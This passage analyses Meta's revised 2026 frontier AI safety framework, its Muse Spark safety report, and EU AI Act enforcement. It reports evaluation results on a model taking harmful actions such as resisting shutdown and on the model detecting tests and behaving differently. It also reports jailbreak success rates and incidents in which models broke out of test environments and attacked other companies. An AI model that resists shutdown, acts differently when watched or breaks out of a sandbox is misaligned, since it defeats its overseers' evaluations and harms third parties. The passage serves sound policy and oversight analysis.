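A Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk have replaced the unnamed leadership team. The Director runs the risk assessments, and the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. Either of them can demand more tests or safeguards. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation, under a protocol that Meta was still developing in April. Meta will also assess the catastrophic risks of using its models inside the company and, "as appropriate", send summaries to "relevant authorities".

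### What the new numbers mean

Meta set no fixed scores in 2025. The revised framework contains several, although Meta presents them as examples and may change them.

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges that involve a single target and few defences. It scores them by pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, then

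pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A pass@10 of 75% requires a success rate of only about 13% per attempt. A model that stays below 75% in every category counts as moderate risk or lower and doesn't need the complex tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it before finishing those tests. The rating stays high if, for instance, the model can compromise a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

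A simple screening test like this can be compatible with the Code. The European Commission text often requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, but it allows a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

For chemical and biological weapons, the numbers measure safeguards. Meta's example uses BioTIER, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and related techniques. A model above moderate risk must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. It could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to about 100 of the prompts when asked directly and about 300 when jailbroken. These are low bars for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because an attacker can keep trying. Meta says it may raise them where the risk is greater.

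For loss of control, a model should score at least 40% on MASK, which measures whether it stays honest under pressure. It should also take harmful actions in no more than 50% of trials on a test of agentic misalignment, which examines behaviour such as resisting shutdown. These thresholds apply only once a model has certain abilities.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK and 47.7% on agentic misalignment, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta launched Muse Spark the day after the date on the framework, so it almost certainly knew these results when it published the limits. The 50% limit would be more convincing if Meta had committed to it before running the test.

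### From "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta also weakened its promise to halt dangerous work. It changed its rule for critical models from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The rule for high-risk models has changed mostly in wording. Under the old rule, Meta would also have reduced the risk to moderate and could then have released the model. At the critical level, the old default was to halt development until Meta had identified adequate mitigations. Now Meta may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which the threshold table doesn't define.

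Elsewhere in the revised framework, Meta sets a stricter condition. It must have safeguards in place and have confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta concedes that the security a critical model needs would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If Meta follows that passage, it would still stop developing such a model, at least for a time.

More models can now reach the critical level, because a model qualifies if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario. The new thresholds also omit the procedure that let Meta reclassify a critical model as high after adding a further obstacle to the framework. Meta has therefore made a weaker promise that covers more cases, and its new rule is closer to the Code's.

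The revised definition of frontier AI includes a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's. Models below this threshold are still covered if they are likely to be more capable in one of the three domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. But if a model falls between the two thresholds and adds no dangerous ability, Meta could have duties under Article 55 and none under its framework.

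### What the chapter asks for that Meta still doesn't promise

The table compares the main gaps of 2025 with the revised text.

| Subject | Meta's framework of April 2026 | What the chapter still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Harmful manipulation; radiological and nuclear risks, which Meta is only studying |
| Thresholds | Contribution to a threat scenario, with example scores | A safety margin and estimates of likelihood |
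| Forecasts | None | Estimated dates for reaching a higher risk tier |
| Yearly review | Adequacy and adherence at least every 12 months, with a public change log | A copy for the AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | "Where appropriate" | Required, with two exemptions |
| Report on each model | Published, with redactions | A fuller report to the AI Office, with random samples from each test |
| Responsibility | Two named posts, an internal governance function and board oversight | Risk monitoring by someone who doesn't run research or products |
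| Security | Baseline controls; "commercially practicable" protection at the critical level | A goal that states which attackers the defences must stop |
| Serious incidents | A response programme, with reports "as appropriate" | First reports within 2 to 15 days |
| Withdrawal after release | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall if necessary |

Harmful manipulation is the largest gap in the risks Meta covers. Meta lists several dangers it wants to study before adding them, including drone swarms and the gradual loss of human oversight, but manipulation isn't among them. Meta also still excludes harms that people have time to remedy, and leaves those to its other safety processes.

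Meta has made its decision-makers easier to identify but not much more independent. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, and nothing in the framework prevents the Chief AI Officer from also running model development.

Meta doesn't mention the AI Office. The office's staff can read the published reports like anyone else, but Meta doesn't promise them the test samples or the six-month development plans that signatories have to supply.

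### The Muse Spark report as a sample of practice

Meta's first report under the new framework is more than 150 pages long and contains the kind of results that Meta left out of the Llama 4 model card. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards was high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower even before safeguards.

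For the weapons rating, Meta used 44 tasks it had developed with the consultancy Faculty. They cover steps at which an attack would otherwise be likely to fail, such as synthesising a chemical or producing a pathogen. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. The table shows how many tasks reached that level for a version of Muse Spark with fewer refusals and for the best of three open-weight models.

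| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

A model that anyone can download did about as well as Muse Spark. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark therefore gave an attacker little uplift. Meta still classed it as high risk, which suggests that the new test makes a practical difference.

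The marking was less certain than it appears from the scores. Experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attack, so Meta left those out of the published results. Meta also used the best open-weight model to mark all the answers, including that model's own. Because the models had no internet access or other tools, Meta treats the scores as a lower bound.

The safeguards did much better than the framework's example requires. Meta AI, the assistant built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the BioTIER prompts, and about 93% to 99% under each of five standard jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 refused about 75% without any jailbreak, but Meta tested that model through its API, without the extra protections of a finished product.

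However, these jailbreaks used fixed templates, and a determined attacker would adapt. In a separate test of requests that break Meta's content rules, adaptive attackers succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's published tests of its weapons safeguards would probably fall short of the Code because they used only fixed templates, while the Code expects state-of-the-art attacks.

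Muse Spark was weaker at cyberattacks. It solved 65.4% of the challenges on the first attempt in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, while Anthropic reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark completed none of ten multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. These results support the moderate rating better than the model's refusal rate would, because refusals can fail.

Meta also used outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In Meta's own tests, the model's output mentioned that it might be undergoing a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. Meta concedes that a sufficiently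 sophisticated model could make a whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour can't rule this out.

For the weapons tests, the outsiders were mainly consultants who helped Meta design tasks and interpret results. It isn't clear whether they would count as independent under the Code. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a more limited outside contribution, in which Meta's own scientists ran a test that university researchers had helped develop. The report therefore shows more outside involvement than the framework guarantees, but not that Meta would have met the Code's requirement.

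Meta's conclusions apply only to the release it was planning. It didn't test what would happen if attackers retrained the model, because it was keeping the weights closed. It also postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons, and it promised further reports for substantially different releases. Meta announced the report with the model on 8 April, but the report is dated 28 April. The published version is therefore either a later edition or came out almost three weeks after launch.

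Meta continued to publish such reports. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* dates to 3 June, found that a version with several agents working together stayed at the same risk levels. On 9 July, Meta (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had again reached high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower risk after them.

Testing also carried risks. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* lists an August 2026 incident in which a Meta model reportedly got onto the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, because of a configuration error, and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta was running the evaluation with Irregular, an outside firm. Involving an outside firm doesn't by itself make a test safe, and incidents like this show why a deadline for reporting them is useful.

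### Why Meta rewrote its framework

If another law required Meta's additions, they are weaker evidence of what the company was willing to do. The most likely candidate is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it applies from 1 January 2026, about three months before Meta's revision. The table compares the duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) with Meta's text and the EU's rules.

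| Subject | SB 53 | Meta's framework of April 2026 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning | At least 10^26, including fine-tuning | More than 10^25 |
| Report on each model | Public, before or at deployment | Public, "in a timely manner" | To the AI Office, with public summaries only if necessary |
| Redactions | Company must describe and justify them | Meta will describe its reasons | Allowed in public summaries |
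| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Summary to "relevant authorities" | No separate report |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; changes published with reasons within 30 days | Yearly review; "timely" publication with reasons | Yearly review of adequacy and adherence; changelog |
| Whistleblowers | Anonymous channel, monthly updates, no retaliation | Anonymous channel, "regular updates", no retaliation | One example of a healthy risk culture |
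| Outside evaluators | Company describes its approach | "Where appropriate" | Required, with two exemptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report "as appropriate" | First report within 2 to 15 days |

Some of the framework's wording is almost identical to that of California's law. The law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", and Meta uses the same phrase for its whistleblower protocol. Meta's example of a danger from autonomous machines repeats the law's words "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

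California's law may explain why Meta stopped counting competitors' models as existing tools. The law doesn't treat a model's answer as a catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend an answer by showing that another chatbot gives the same one.

SB 53 could also have encouraged Meta to drop the words "Stop development". A large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That gives companies a reason to avoid absolute promises, though a fine of that size would matter little to Meta. Anthropic had also dropped its pause commitments soon after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Meta gives no reason in its log for dropping the words.

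It is less clear whether the law's main duties already applied to Meta. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names Meta among the developers the law covers, but coverage depends on the computing power used to train a model, and even Behemoth would probably have fallen below the threshold. A company is also covered once it starts training a model intended to pass the threshold, so Meta may have been preparing for later models.

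Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains the revision as a response to more advanced models needing stronger protections, and doesn't mention any law. There is good evidence that Meta's models had improved. On a test of practical virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, compared with 26.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that it had rebuilt its methods and could now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Greater capability explains the high-risk rating and the new tests for loss of control, but it doesn't explain why Meta would adopt California's language on whistleblowers.

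Competitors' practice probably shaped the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing long safety reports with their models, and Meta compares Muse Spark with their systems throughout. This influence is hard to separate from the Code's, because the Code's drafters also drew on what leading companies were doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to individual safety measures in the Code's third draft.

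Meta also seems to have used parts of the Code's safety chapter without signing it. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but Meta's promise to check both adequacy and adherence and to look 12 months ahead more closely matches the Code. METR's sample framework (2025) has sections on when to reassess the framework, what resources to provide and how to log changes, and Meta's revision now covers all of these. In the Muse Spark report, Meta writes of "systemic risks" of theft and of "post-market monitoring", both terms from EU law, and says that it keeps an inventory of where its model weights are. The Code calls for such an inventory.

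### Unwilling to do the work, or to answer to the AI Office

The revision makes it hard to argue that Meta was unwilling to do safety work in general. California law required some of this work, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards and only made developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Meta could have published much less and still complied. It also rated its model as high risk when it could have pointed to an equally capable model that was already available.

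The argument that Meta is unwilling is stronger when limited to outside supervision. Meta has not promised mandatory outside evaluation, deadlines for incident reports or Model Reports for the AI Office, all of which would let outsiders check its decisions. By mid-2026, it had already written much of what goes into a Model Report, so sending one would have taken relatively little extra work. Reluctance to be supervised would be a better explanation than the cost of the tests for why Meta still hadn't signed.

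California's SB 53 made it easier for Meta to keep that distance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the public reports that SB 53 requires with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. Meta chose to publish, which gives outsiders more information than the Code would but also lets Meta decide which tests to describe and in how much detail.

Harmful manipulation fits this pattern less well. Assessing it would require new safety work as well as reporting, and the results could be awkward for Meta's social networks. The original suspicion that Meta didn't want to do the work is still plausible for this one risk.

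Refusing to sign was also a poor way to avoid supervision, because companies outside the Code could expect more inspections, as Euronews reported at the time. A company that sincerely believed the Code went beyond the law might have acted much as Meta did, improving its own framework and declining the extra duties to the AI Office.

The 2026 framework is also limited evidence of what Meta wanted in July 2025, because in the meantime Meta had trained a much more capable model and a new state law had taken effect. Meta may have been unwilling in 2025 to do some of the work it chose to do nine months later.

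## Enforcement since August 2026 and Meta's position as a non-signatory

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Meta still hasn't signed the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### The Commission's powers

The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission exercises them through the AI Office:

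- Requesting information. Companies must answer a formal request. If one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to answer, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.
- Evaluating models. Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model if documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access to the model.
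- Ordering measures. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Imposing fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be liable for refusing access or giving misleading information, even if its model is safe.

Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which matters most for open-weight models, since a recall can't reach downloaded copies.

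Article 101 bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, which gives

maximum fine ≈ 0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* suggests a slightly higher figure. It puts 6% of Meta's turnover at more than €12 billion, so 3% would be more than €6 billion, or about $6.5 billion at the article's exchange rate. The €15 million alternative doesn't matter for Meta, because 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

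The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, so a first fine would probably be well below the maximum. Meta could also afford the fine. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by most US states over harm to young users. An order to withdraw a model might worry Meta more, since it builds its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

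### Meta's status and its models in the EU

Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and as of early December there were no reports that it had signed since. The Commission has also not announced a case against Meta under the AI Act.

There is only indirect public evidence of which Muse models Meta offers in the EU. Providers must publish a training summary for models they place on the EU market, so Meta's summary for Muse Spark suggests that it offers that model there or planned to. The evidence is stronger for Muse Glimmer, because Meta published its weights under a licence that doesn't exclude Europeans. Neither fact shows whether later versions of Muse Spark are available in the EU. Meta launched a product called Muse in the UK in November 2026, but the AI Act doesn't apply there.

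Meta also hasn't published how much computing power it used to train its leading models, so outsiders can't tell which of them are above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta would find it difficult to argue that they belong in a lower class, given how it advertises them. Constantin reports that Alexandr Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Such claims are hard to check, but they would give the Commission a reason to consider designating the model as a systemic-risk model if Meta offers it in the EU and it falls below the threshold.

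Meta has said little in public about how it complies without the Code. Its main public evidence is the 2026 framework, the preparedness reports for Muse Spark and the training summary. Meta may have given the Commission a fuller account, such as a gap analysis, which it does not have to publish.

Harmful manipulation is a likely weak point in that account. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, when enforcement began, the Commission said providers of the most advanced models must address this risk and threats to fundamental rights. That duty also applies to non-signatories. Meta's framework covers neither risk, so Meta would have to show that it assesses them elsewhere.

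### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of 24 August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had asked developers of advanced models about four subjects:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
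- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

A non-signatory that received these questions would have to explain how it handles some of the Code's most demanding points, including outside evaluation, which Meta still leaves to its own discretion.

A second set of requests concerned copyright. According to Euractiv, these went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

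Reports differ on how many companies received questions. Euractiv wrote that more than 30 had received the copyright questions alone. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives that figure as the total for all requests. Virkkunen's later figures support The Star's version. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty.

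It isn't publicly known whether Meta received a request. On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She did not name Meta. When Euractiv asked Meta in August whether the Commission had contacted it, Meta did not immediately reply. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply either, and both turned out to have received requests, so Meta's silence is weak evidence of whether it received one.

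There are reasons to think Meta received the safety questions. If its claims about Muse Spark are roughly right, Meta is among the ten or so companies with the most advanced models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also reports that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Meta could have been one of these.

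Meta is less likely to have received the copyright questions, because it had published a training summary for Muse Spark. It would still have met the criteria for receiving them if it had ignored informal questions.

The requests may matter for Kaplan's complaint that the Code went beyond the law. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models. Outside evaluation is the clearest case of a duty that the Code adds to the Act, so Meta's objection would be stronger if the Commission made such evaluation compulsory for everyone. Guidance on how to do it well doesn't make it compulsory, and the Commission can reasonably ask about outside evaluation when it assesses a company's safety work.

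### How the Commission has treated signatories and non-signatories

In July 2025, the Commission warned that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny. The first months of enforcement don't show whether this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American companies that Virkkunen named, have both signed the Code but still received formal questions. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests, which would have been a good reason to question them whether or not they had signed.

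The advantage of signing may be clearer in day-to-day contact with the AI Office. Signatories meet the office in the Signatory Taskforce (the European Commission publishes its rules of procedure and member list). A signatory that is unsure what counts as an adequate outside evaluation can ask there before it releases a model. Meta has to ask the AI Office separately or wait for a formal request.

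The AI Office's limited staff could widen this difference. Agence Europe reported before August that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. That is about four for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions. Checking a report that follows the Code takes less time than working out whether a company's own method achieves the same result. A non-signatory could therefore face more questions, as the Commission warned, or wait longer before anyone examines its answers closely.

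The lack of an AI Act case against Meta doesn't show that the Commission is satisfied, because its other cases against the company have moved slowly. It opened proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. It made Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions binding on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. That was more than two and a half years after the proceedings opened, but only four months after AI Act enforcement began.

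The Commission has also acted against Meta over AI under other laws. In October, it published an order requiring Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp while the Commission investigates, as MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. On 3 December, it preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, including ones in which AI-generated content impersonates public figures. According to RTTNews' *Meta Faces EU Preliminary Breach Finding Over Scam Ads* (2026), Meta can respond before the Commission decides. Signing the Code would not have protected Meta in either case, because neither concerns the duties the Code covers.

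The November settlement shows that Meta could also take on enforceable commitments on model safety without signing the Code. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a provider whose model carries systemic risk can offer to reduce that risk during talks with the Commission, which can then make the offer binding.

### What Meta would have had to report in August 2026

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had intruded on another company's systems during a test. Meta may also have had to report the intrusion to the AI Office, depending on which model was involved and how much harm the intrusion caused.

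If the model carried systemic risk, Meta had to report any serious incident. The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious property damage or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A brief intrusion that did no lasting damage might not qualify under that definition. However, the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, which could include an attack on an outside company even if the model destroyed nothing.

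If the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory would have had five days to send a first report. As a non-signatory, Meta could have argued for more time, for example to find out what the model had done, but would have had to justify the delay if the Commission asked. The Act requires a report to the AI Office, so telling the public would not have been enough.

According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. That attack also began during testing, so if Meta did not report a similar event, the Commission could ask why. No public statement makes clear whether Meta did. The Star reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with the companies over the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents but gave no details.

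### The code that Meta did sign

In July 2026, Meta signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. The code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and visible labels on deepfakes. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and has the same maximum fines as the duties for general-purpose models.

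*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) describes two sections of the code that companies can sign separately. In the first, developers of AI systems commit to marking content, giving people a way to detect it, making both methods reliable, documenting their compliance, and cooperating continuously with market surveillance authorities. In the second, companies that use such systems commit to labelling deepfakes and certain published texts, training staff, and correcting missing labels.

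In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice-president for public policy in Europe, presented the decision to sign as a continuation of Meta's own work. Reinisch wrote that the company had announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) also names Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

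PPC Land (2026) argues that a company can reject the Code for general-purpose models and accept the labelling code without contradiction, because they cover different duties. That is legally correct, but Meta's acceptance of the labelling code is still evidence of why it rejected the earlier one. Independent experts wrote both codes in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission and the AI Board approved both. Neither code guarantees that a signatory complies with the law, and companies that refuse either one may face greater scrutiny. Meta evidently had no lasting objection to voluntary EU codes in general, or to this way of writing them. If its refusal in 2025 rested on a legal principle, the principle must have concerned the contents of that particular Code.

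The amount of work required is a simpler explanation for the different decisions, but it can't explain why Meta also refused the earlier Code's much lighter Transparency chapter. Meta had already been labelling AI-generated content for two years, so the new commitments were close to its existing practice. That Code's Safety and Security chapter would have required much more work.

The approach of enforcement also doesn't explain why Meta signed the labelling code but not the general-purpose AI Code. The Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking the rules covered by each code on the same day, and Meta signed the labelling code only days before that.

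### Voluntary promises outside the EU

On 29 September 2026, Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the European approach.

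An outside auditor and a board committee resemble measures in the Code, although auditing a company's controls differs from testing its models. Meta was therefore willing to promise some outside checks when no regulator could enforce the promise. This fits the view that Meta objects more to supervision by the AI Office than to safety work.

The accord is weak evidence for that view, however, because companies that accept EU supervision signed it too. Among its signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta also had a political reason to join, since refusing would have set it apart from its main competitors in front of the American president, whose support against the EU it had said it would seek.

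Meta's arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to be supervised. When Meta launched Muse in the UK, it committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta will report regularly to the ICO, which has legal powers over the company and will be able to examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. However, the scheme concerns personal data, and the ICO had already pressed Meta about its legal responsibilities before the launch. Meta may have accepted the scheme because it made the launch easier. It had no comparable reason to sign the Code, since companies can release models in the EU without signing.
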